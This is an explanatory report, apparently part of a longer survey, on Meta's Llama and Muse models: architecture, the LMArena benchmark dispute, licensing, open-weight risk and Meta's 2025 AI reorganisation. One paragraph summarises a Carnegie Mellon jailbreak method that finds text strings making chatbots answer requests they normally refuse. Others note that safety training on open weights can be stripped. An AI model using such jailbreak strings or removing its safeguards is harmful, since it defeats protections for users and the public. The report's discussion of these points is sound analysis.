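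In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, known as experts. A small network called a router chooses which to use for each token. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's public documents, Maverick alternates ordinary layers with layers that have 128 experts plus one shared block. In those layers, each token goes through the shared block and one expert, so the model uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

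Training Maverick took about 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24, operations, counting only the active weights. That's about a seventeenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet Meta reported that Maverick scored 69.8% on the hardest set of GPQA questions, compared with 49.0% for the older model, and 43.4% on a programming test, compared with 27.7%. The drawback is that the computer still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

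Llama 4 could also process images, and Meta advertised a context length of 10 million tokens for Scout, the smaller model. Meta had trained Scout on sequences of only 256,000 tokens and relied on changes to how the network represents word order to handle longer ones. Customers often got much less than the advertised length. The hosting company Cloudflare initially offered 131,000 tokens because longer texts use a lot of memory.

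Maverick's training cost was low partly because Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, as its teacher. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion weights, 288 billion of them active. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text. A teacher also provides its probabilities for all the other tokens, so the smaller model can learn, for example, that "sofa" would have been almost as good as "couch". Meta trained Maverick on both the actual next tokens and Behemoth's probabilities, a method known as distillation.

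Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it in April 2025. If Meta trained it on the 30 trillion tokens it described, the run took at least 5.2 × 10^25 operations, over a third more than Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's leaders were worried about its abilities and delayed the release. The company never published the weights, so outsiders could not check the benchmark results it had reported.

### The LMArena dispute

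Meta also announced a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public ranking known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates scores from the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time. Maverick's score put it in second place, ahead of GPT-4o.

The model with that score was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena also changed its rules.

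*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site before releasing Llama 4. It also found that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had benefited from private testing. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if none of them is tuned for the ranking. If all 27 models were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Luck of this size is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places, though, and tuning the model to please voters probably contributed more.

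Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions, which Meta denied. LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been fudged a little and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. He did not run the Llama team and had a new company to promote by the time he spoke, but he was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out. His account fits what Meta had acknowledged about LMArena and suggests that the practice extended to other benchmarks, but it does not establish that Meta trained on the test questions.

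### After Llama

Llama 4 is still the newest version of Llama. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark in its own assistant, Meta AI. People can keep using and modifying the Llama weights they have, but Llama 4's training data ends in August 2024, so users have to supply any more recent information. Meta also has a newer downloadable model, Muse Glimmer, with less than a tenth as many weights as Maverick.

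## How open was Llama, and what did releasing it achieve?

Anyone who downloads Llama has to accept Meta's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research for the first version. Meta opened Llama 2 to most businesses in July 2023, and Zuckerberg promoted the release as open source. The new licence still had restrictions that open-source licences don't, and Meta kept most of them through Llama 4.

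### What the licence allowed

Businesses could use Llama for free, alter it, build products on it and pass on copies, but very large companies needed separate permission. In Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, this rule covered any company whose products, including those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta could refuse permission for any reason. The rule first appeared with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals, mentioning TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

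The user count covered only the month before a version's release, so the rule affected almost only companies that were already very large. A start-up that later grew past 700 million users could keep using the version it had, but it would need permission for the next one.

Everyone else still had to follow an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews, impersonating people without their consent and passing off the model's output as human work. Anyone who builds a product on Llama must also tell users about known dangers. The policy bans military use too, though Meta made an exception for American agencies in November 2024. The policy also does not grant people and companies based in the European Union the right to use Llama 4's multimodal models. Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, so it can enforce these rules mainly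 against companies that use Llama openly.

Anyone who passed on copies of Llama also had to include a text file with Meta's copyright notice. From Llama 3 onwards, public products had to carry a label too, which for Llama 3 itself was "Built with Meta Llama 3", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, says that almost no one complies with such rules (Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

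The restriction that mattered most to other AI developers was a ban on using Llama's outputs to train other language models. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported the ban in Llama 2's licence, and Llama 3 had a similar one. A company could sell Llama's answers to 100,000 customer questions, but the only language model it could use them to improve was Llama itself.

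Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when its largest model had become good enough to help train smaller ones. Developers could now train any model on Llama's answers, but if they distributed the result, its name had to begin with "Llama". This gave Meta free advertising from a practice it had previously banned to avoid helping competitors. A company that wanted its own brand still had a reason to train on another model's answers.

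### Open weights, but not open source

The Open Source Initiative objected as soon as Llama 2 came out. Under its definition of open-source software, a licence may not discriminate against groups of people, as the 700-million-user rule does, or against fields of activity, as the acceptable use policy does. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation welcomed the wider access to powerful AI but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

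In October 2024 the organisation published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to publish the data itself.

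Meta released Llama 4's weights, but the model falls short on the other requirements. The largest companies have to ask permission to use it, and the use policy excludes some purposes. Meta also discloses too little about the data for anyone to rebuild the model. Llama 4's entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models item by item, quotes Meta's description of the data as a mix of publicly available and other material.

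Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier definitions did not cover the complexity of today's models. It has a point, because AI models have no exact equivalent of source code. Programmers write and edit an ordinary program's source code, so publishing it lets others work on the program in the same way. People can modify a model by fine-tuning its weights, but they can't read the weights to find out what it learned or from where. Reasonable people can disagree about how much of the training data a developer should have to describe.

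But this reply doesn't justify the licence, because a rule against certain users works the same way whether the file contains a program or a list of weights. The Open Source Initiative made this argument about Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, saying that nobody needed the new AI definition to see that the licence denied users basic freedoms. It added that the Free Software Foundation had reached a similar conclusion about Llama 3.1.

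Meta has since released a model without these restrictions. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Under this licence, anyone may use, change and sell the model, however large their company, as long as they meet a few conditions, mainly keeping the legal notices and marking the files they change. The software developer Simon Willison called this an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*).

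Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the model open source. The Apache licence on the weights fits that description, but the 2024 definition also requires the training code and information about the data, which the licence does not provide.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving models away

Zuckerberg explained his reasons in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published with Llama 3.1. He wanted to ensure that Meta would never depend on a competitor for AI. Meta's apps reach people through phones, and he was still angry about how Apple had used its control over the iPhone. *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source* (2024) quotes his complaint that Apple taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules and blocks new products. If Meta built its assistant on OpenAI's or Google's model, that company could do the same.

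Meta could have built its own model for this reason and still kept the weights private. To justify publishing them, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix. He argued that if only Meta used Llama, only Meta would improve the software around it, but if thousands of companies used it, chip makers would adapt their products to it and programmers would make it cheaper to run, which would benefit Meta too. He wrote that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs so that suppliers could standardise on them.

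Zuckerberg said that other developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own equipment for about half the cost of a closed model such as GPT-4o. A company's actual savings would depend on how busy its servers are, because it pays for the hardware even when nobody is using it. If the estimate assumed constant use, the savings would disappear for a company whose servers were idle half the time.

His last argument was that Meta would lose very little because, as in FAIR's early days, it did not sell access to models. He also thought competition was so intense that any one model would give others only a brief advantage. His political case, in the part of the letter that appears in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, was that open models would spread the benefits of AI more widely and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

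### What people built with Llama

Llama was the most popular family of downloadable models in 2023 and 2024. By December 2024 Meta counted 650 million downloads of Llama and its derivatives, and more than 85,000 derivative models on Hugging Face. In March 2025 Zuckerberg announced that downloads had passed one billion. Download totals don't show how many people used Llama, since software can fetch the same file every time a server starts. Many derivatives are copies in a different file format or slight variations that few people ever run.

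Some of the most important work with Llama began within weeks of its first release. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest Llama on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, could follow instructions reasonably well and cost them less than $600. They could do this only because Meta had already paid to train the underlying model. The same month, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program for running Llama on an ordinary laptop.

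Researchers also used Llama to study weaknesses in other chatbots. In July 2023 a group led by Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for finding strings of text that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The method requires access to a model's weights, so the group used open models, mainly Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had built from Llama. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Developers of those models could then work on fixing the weakness, but attackers could also use the method.

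These examples support Zuckerberg's argument about shared tools. Three years later, llama.cpp is one of the programs that can run Meta's new models, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). But such tools run other companies' models just as well, and outsiders improved the software around Llama much more than Llama itself. Linux improves when people contribute changes to one shared system. The people who fine-tuned Llama instead produced thousands of separate models, and Meta could not simply combine their changes into the next version.

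### How Chinese developers overtook Llama

Because these tools were not tied to Llama, users could easily switch to a better model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, under the permissive MIT licence. It also published smaller models trained on R1's answers, including two fine-tuned versions of Llama. Meta released Llama 4 in April to a poor reception, and did not release another Llama or Muse model for download until Muse Glimmer 16 months later.

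By spring 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-model downloads worldwide, and Chinese teams had made all six of the most widely used base models, according to a Chinese state media report relayed in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китайските модели с отворен код се интегрират дълбоко в реалната икономика*. The state media attributed the download share to the largest platform for open models, apparently Hugging Face. These figures are third-hand and come from a source with an interest in the result, but AFP's October 2026 report, in Vanguard's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), also describes Chinese developers as dominant. It names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as front-runners.

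American companies also use Chinese open models. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, recent data suggested that US businesses accounted for 30% to 46% of business use of these models through services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many different models. The estimate excludes companies that download a model and run it on their own servers, even though these companies benefit most from having the weights.

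Meta seems to have lost its lead because its models fell behind, rather than because people preferred Chinese ones. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. But he estimates that, until mid-October 2026, more than 20 Chinese models were better than the best open model from a Western company. If he is right on both points, Llama could have kept many of its users if its models had stayed close to the best.

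Openness also helped the Chinese companies more than it could help Meta. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and few people noticed it. It then began publishing its models' weights and slowly gained a following among programmers, as Graham and Xu recount in *Kimi's Tightrope*. Moonshot was founded in 2023 and was almost unknown in the United States, so free publicity was very valuable to it. Meta, by contrast, already had billions of users when it released Llama.

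### Closed models and a partial return

Meta's leaders began to back away from open release in the summer of 2025. In July, a few weeks after founding MSL, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026, Meta did not release the weights of its first Muse model, Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models (Ars Technica, 2026).

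He began to keep that promise on 10 August with Muse Glimmer. Meta had distilled it from a larger Muse model, and it was small enough to run on a good personal computer. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words on Meta's approach to AI, and the company said it would release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported.

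Meta released the model just over nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed that this was the promised version. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and has a context length of a million tokens. Lambert agreed with the claim in the title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), saying that no other American open model came close. He placed it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that had been out for about two or three months.

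Meta had announced the more capable Muse Wonder three days earlier and kept it closed. Wang said that, for reasons of safety and capability, Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models". *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a near-reversal of what Zuckerberg had said five weeks before, when he called it quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements may conflict less than that suggests, because Zuckerberg could have meant models that a company keeps entirely for its own use, and customers can pay to use Muse Wonder. But his 2024 letter argued for publishing Meta's best model, and the company no longer does so.

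The new licence also differs from both Llama's and Muse Glimmer's. It most resembles the one that Moonshot introduced for Kimi K3 in July:

| Model | Companies that need a separate agreement | Label required on products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | More than 700 million monthly users at release | "Built with Llama" |
| Muse Glimmer | None | None |
| Muse Spark Open | Sellers of access to the model with revenue above $20 million a year | "Built with Muse" |
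| Kimi K3 | Sellers of access to the model with revenue above $20 million a year | Only for companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |

The threshold for Muse Spark Open comes from Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, which gives it as an annual figure. Lambert gives it as $20 million a month and doesn't limit it to companies that sell access. The annual figure seems more likely, since Financial Express describes the clause in more detail and Moonshot uses the same threshold for hosting companies. Lambert also criticises the new licence for its acceptable use policy and for applying its conditions to the model's outputs. He thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs, though Financial Express says they can. Companies may use the model internally without a separate agreement.

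Llama's licence let a cloud company with $1 billion in revenue sell access to the model without paying Meta, provided it had fewer than 700 million users. The new licence requires such a company to make a deal first. Graham and Xu call Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every company that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to use these deals to get a share of the revenue. Meta can now do the same.

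### How much of the 2024 case still holds?

Meta changed the licence because in 2026 it had begun selling access to its models through a service called Meta Model API. Suppose it charged $1 per million tokens that a customer sends and $4 per million that the model writes. A company that sent a billion tokens a month and got back 200 million would pay $1,800. If Meta published the same model with no conditions, a hosting company could charge less because it would not have to recover training costs. Zuckerberg's argument that Meta had no sales to lose is therefore out of date.

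His argument about dependence still holds, but it was always a better reason to build a model than to publish one. Muse Wonder keeps Meta from depending on OpenAI and Google just as well with its weights private. Meta has also become friendlier with Apple, the company Zuckerberg complained about. The two worked together to make Muse Spark Open run on two linked Mac Studio computers, and Zuckerberg publicly thanked Apple and its new chief executive, John Ternus. Mint reported that the linked computers can have up to a terabyte of memory. That is enough for the model's 816 billion weights at one byte each, but not at the usual two.

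The case for shared tools has held up best. Mint also reported that Meta contributed new code for graphics chips with the October release. Meta says the code makes individual operations up to 3.95 times as fast, but the gain for the whole system was only 3% on one of AMD's chips. Outsiders will now test and improve this code, and Meta can use their improvements in its closed products. However, Meta needs to publish only a reasonably good model to get this benefit.

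Zuckerberg's point about competition may explain the timing. By October, anyone could download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so Meta gave its rivals little by publishing a weaker model. Publishing Muse Wonder would have given them much more. The compromise makes commercial sense because Meta sells its best model and uses an older one to win back developers and put pressure on Chinese competitors.

### Is it safe to publish the weights?

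Wang also gave safety as a reason for keeping the best models closed. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, just as outsiders often find and fix security faults in open-source software. He also thought it dangerous for a few companies to control powerful AI, and expected that well-resourced institutions could hold off individual attackers if both had the same models.

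The comparison with software works better for finding faults than for repairing them. Zou's group found a serious weakness because it had access to the weights. A web browser's developer can send a fix to every user. Meta can publish a corrected model, but it cannot recall the old one or stop people from removing its safeguards, and people who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old version.

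The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* gives cybersecurity as an example of the benefits of open weights. People who defend computer systems can use an open model to look for weaknesses that a closed model might refuse to discuss, though attackers could do the same. The editorial also warns that the powerful abilities of open models become harder to monitor once the models have spread widely.

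A useful way to weigh these effects is to ask about marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people would do with existing tools. If 100 people a year would carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without a new model, and 103 would with it, the marginal risk is three attacks, even if all 103 attackers use the new model. Zuckerberg made a similar comparison in his letter, asking whether a model would help people do more harm than they could with a search engine. In 2024 a group led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford reviewed the research on misuse of open models and found too little evidence to show how much risk they added. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights on the evidence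 then available, but said the government should keep watching for signs of danger.

Models have become far more capable since then, so these findings are a poor guide to the newest ones. They also show only that nobody had measured the risk well, not that it was low. A good test would compare how far people get on a dangerous task with the new model, with the best existing alternatives, and with only a search engine. The group with the new model would need a version without its refusals, because a determined attacker would remove them.

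By this standard, the marginal risk of Muse Spark Open is probably smaller than its abilities alone would suggest, because stronger Chinese models were already available. But it still adds some risk, because it can run on two Mac Studios, which can't hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. And if Lambert is right that Western models attract more users, some people who would never have tried Kimi will try Meta's model.

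Comparing a new model with existing ones can also justify too much harm. If ten developers in turn each release a slightly better model, and each release leads to three more attacks, the total rises by 30 even though each developer added only three. Each can also point to the models already available, including those that earlier releases encouraged others to publish. To avoid this, a developer has to consider how competitors will respond to its release as well as what they have already released.

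Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people could run it without the filters on the version Meta hosts, and it advised them to add their own. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a widely used index of AI ability by only about one point. Mint reported that the model had also met the release criteria in Meta's scaling framework. The extra training should help in products whose developers leave it in place, but it offers much less protection against someone who tries to undo it.

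The argument that people can already get similar models elsewhere is weaker for Muse Wonder. Lambert ranks it with the leading closed models from OpenAI and Google, so releasing it might give people abilities that no other downloadable model offers. That supports Wang's decision to keep it closed for now, though by the same reasoning Meta could release it as soon as a competitor released an equally good downloadable model.

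## Why did Meta reorganize its AI work in 2025, and what has come of it?

Meta created the division behind Muse Wonder in June 2025, after Zuckerberg lost patience with the people building Llama. By then, FAIR and the company's product teams had been at odds for more than two years.

### FAIR and the product teams

In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, and many researchers left. That November the company released Galactica, a language model for writing scientific text. It produced false and racist passages, and Meta withdrew it after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. ChatGPT also made things up, but it became a hit and left Meta looking far behind.

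FAIR helped Meta recover with the first Llama, but more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months, Goldman (2025) writes in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. Many left over a fight for computing power with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Two of those who left founded Mistral AI, a French start-up worth $6 billion by April 2025, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

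In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and the GenAI organization into a single group, a move that a former FAIR leader called a "blow". GenAI, under Ahmad Al-Dahle, built Llama 4 with little involvement from FAIR. Seven former employees, many of them from FAIR, told Goldman that the lab got less computing power than the generative AI teams and that Meta had steadily pushed exploratory research aside. Meta refused to discuss how it divides its computing power.

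Some former employees thought the change was natural or even welcome. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, called the lab's early freedom a "honeymoon period". Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, because companies that want fundamental research should give money to universities.

Joelle Pineau, who had run FAIR for two years, announced her resignation in early April 2025, days before Llama 4 came out. Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) noted that she was leaving at a time of intense competition. LeCun told Goldman that this was "a new beginning" for FAIR, which could return to long-term research because GenAI now handled the products. Rob Fergus, one of the lab's founders, returned from Google DeepMind in May to lead it.

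### The Scale AI deal

According to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, Llama 4's poor reception was the last in a series of setbacks, and people inside Meta increasingly feared that rivals were pulling further ahead. Zuckerberg had already begun looking for outside help. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), drawing on a podcast on which both men appeared, reports that he messaged Alexandr Wang on WhatsApp in April 2025 and that the two then spoke. Two days later Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. He advised gathering a small team of exceptional people and letting them rebuild the work.

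Wang had never led the training of a leading model. His company, Scale AI, sold training data to companies that built such models, so he knew a lot about what other laboratories were buying. Evans (2025), in *15 June 2025*, describes Scale as managing around 100,000 contractors who write and label examples, the kind of work that went into Llama 2-Chat. Exame reports that Wang's ability to recruit also influenced Zuckerberg's choice.

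In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which valued the company at about $29 billion, four times its value in 2021. The money went partly to Scale and partly to its shareholders, including Wang. It was not his salary, although headlines sometimes gave that impression. Wang stopped running Scale but kept a seat on its board.

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so it did not formally take control of the company. At the time, Meta was waiting for a judge to decide whether it had to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and an outright takeover would have attracted more attention from the competition authorities who had brought that case.

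Evans points out that Meta paid almost $20 billion for WhatsApp in 2014, about 10% of its own market value, while the Scale stake cost less than 1%. But WhatsApp came with hundreds of millions of users. Scale's main customers were Meta's competitors, who now had good reason to find another supplier, and Scale laid off 14% of its staff a month after the deal. The deal makes more sense as a way to hire Wang quickly than as an investment in data labelling.

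### Recruiting for the new lab

Zuckerberg also tried to buy other start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, refused to sell his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Disagreements over price and strategy ended talks with the search company Perplexity and with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Meta then hired Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, and his investment partner Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub.

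Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, writing to researchers directly and inviting them to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. One researcher thought his message was a hoax and did not answer for days. When Zuckerberg announced MSL on 30 June, he named eleven new recruits, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Meta has confirmed that it spent heavily on these people, but not what it paid each of them. In October 2025 it told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, partly because of "AI talent" hired that year (The Independent, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). Figures for individuals come from the press and from competitors. The best-known is a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led work on Apple's foundation models. The New York Times reported offers between $1 million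 and $100 million to employees of OpenAI and Google.

Other figures are disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people could get that much and that it was not simply a signing bonus. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch turned Meta down that summer but joined the company in October.

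These disagreements arise partly because people count different things. A typical package combines a salary, a signing bonus and shares that the employee receives in instalments, usually over four years. Some of the shares may also depend on performance. If an offer consists of $200 million in shares, paid in equal quarterly instalments over four years, each instalment is worth $12.5 million at the starting share price. Someone who leaves after seven months has received two instalments, worth $25 million at that price, but a newspaper can still truthfully report a $200 million offer.

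The structure also gives people a reason to stay when the share price rises. ABC Color reported that Meta's shares had gained almost 50% in 2026 by late October. Shares not yet received that were worth $100 million at the start of the year would have been worth nearly $150 million by then.

Some candidates turned Meta down despite the money it offered. An investor quoted by Fortune (2025) had heard of three who chose OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers had doubts about Meta's technology and its constant reorganizations, and many already owned shares in their own fast-growing employers.

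### Four teams and LeCun's exit

In August 2025 Wang split MSL into four teams:

- TBD Lab, led by Wang himself, builds the large language models.
- FAIR does longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns models into things people use.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, runs the computing systems for training.

Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became MSL's chief scientist in July. His appointment partly answered the complaint that Wang was not a researcher, since Zhao could direct the science while Wang ran the organization. Meta then had two chief scientists. LeCun kept his title at FAIR but now reported to Wang, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. FAIR's new task was to develop ideas that could later be used to train larger models.

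In October, The Information reported that Meta had started requiring additional review before FAIR could publish its papers, and that LeCun had talked about stepping down. Later that month, Meta cut about 600 of MSL's roughly 3,000 jobs, from FAIR, products and infrastructure but not from TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to build a company around his own research on world models. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* says he quit rather than report to Wang. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that Wang was young and inexperienced in research, and that nobody tells a researcher like himself what to do. He also complained that MSL's new recruits were committed entirely to language models. The scientific disagreement alone was probably enough to make him leave.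 Meta had put most of its money and its highest-paid people into a method that LeCun had publicly called a dead end, and he could raise money for his own plan elsewhere.

### Changes since LeCun left

In January 2026 Zuckerberg put Gross and Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, in charge of Meta Compute, a programme to build much larger data centres. In March he gave Maher Saba, a vice-president at Reality Labs, a new applied AI engineering group to run. One of its two teams builds tools, and the other collects data and tests models. According to an internal memo described in The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, Saba reports to Bosworth, and each manager can have up to 50 people.

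The new group set off reports that Wang was losing power. Collecting training data was Scale's business, so giving that work to a group outside Wang's division was odd. Sources at Meta told NDTV that the new group did not reduce his role. NDTV also relays a New York Times account of a dispute in which Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google and OpenAI, while Bosworth and Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to make products people would use. Wang also reportedly found Zuckerberg's close supervision suffocating.

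Later events support Meta's narrow claim that Wang stayed in charge of the models. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined MSL in August, reporting directly to Wang. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026, so Meta was his third employer in a year.

Meta also appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice-president of AI research in June. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, quotes her hope that agents will be "economically valuable". FAIR's founders had protected researchers from being judged on the economic value of their work.

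The company has kept buying start-ups for MSL. In November it acquired Conductor, whose app lets a programmer run several AI coding agents at once (Dina, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, 2026). Less than a week later, Janardhan announced he would leave in early 2027. He had joined Facebook in 2009 and played a key part in building its data centres and networks (财经网, *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职*, 2026). His departure may matter more than that of any single researcher, because Meta is in the middle of its largest ever building programme.

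### What MSL has released

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after MSL began, and said it had rebuilt its systems for developing AI "from the ground up" in that time. It had kept the first model small to check its methods before spending more on a larger one. With Behemoth, by contrast, it had started with a huge model that it never released.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, ranked Muse Spark among the five best. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Llama 4 Maverick trailed DeepSeek's V3 in the company's results. In June 2026, the Financial Times called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model so far and said Wang was beginning to "eke out results" after early research problems. The report also ran in Ars Technica as *Inside Meta's attempts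 to play catch-up with AI* (2026).

Meta followed with version 1.1, then 1.2 by August and 1.3 by October. It also released Muse, an agent that can fill in web forms, track prices and manage a calendar. Wang later said he and Zuckerberg had delayed it for months over safety, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, arrived in October. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder Meta's "first frontier model", which amounts to saying that Muse Spark was not one. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* frontier gives these scores on Artificial Analysis' main index:

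| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

A difference of one or two points means little, but Meta is clearly close to the leaders. Its results on specialist tests were mixed. Muse Wonder Full scored 13.1 on a test of legal work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 8.6, and narrowly led on financial research. It came third on health questions with 62.3, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 65.6 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. Meta also cites a lead on the Personal Superintelligence Index, but that is weaker evidence because the test is named after Meta's slogan.

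Most customers can't use Muse Wonder Full, the model that came closest to the top. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* explains that it is only for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming product, while developers who buy API access get the ordinary version.

Meta designed both models for long tasks. A feature called Active Memory carries earlier instructions and decisions into later conversations, and another called Active Focus helps an agent try a different approach when something fails. Meta says that Muse Wonder Full did better on personal and professional tasks than expected from the trend across its Spark models, and attributes this to a stronger underlying model. It acknowledges that the models still make errors in tasks with many steps, and recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action.

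### Agents that fell short

Meta has been less successful at building agents that can take over work, an ability that index scores don't measure. In July 2026 it admitted that AI agents were lagging but said a new model was catching up, according to Stacked Marketer's *Meta admits AI agents are lagging*.

*Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, August 2026) describes a plan to reorganize the company around AI and lay off thousands of people. Meta reportedly dropped it because the AI wasn't good enough. If the report is right, this is unusually good evidence about Meta's agents, because the company had a strong financial reason to go ahead and could test the systems on its own work. But the decision came before Muse Wonder, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

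Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, nearly 12,000 (15%) fewer than a year earlier. That doesn't mean AI agents took over those people's work.

### The bill

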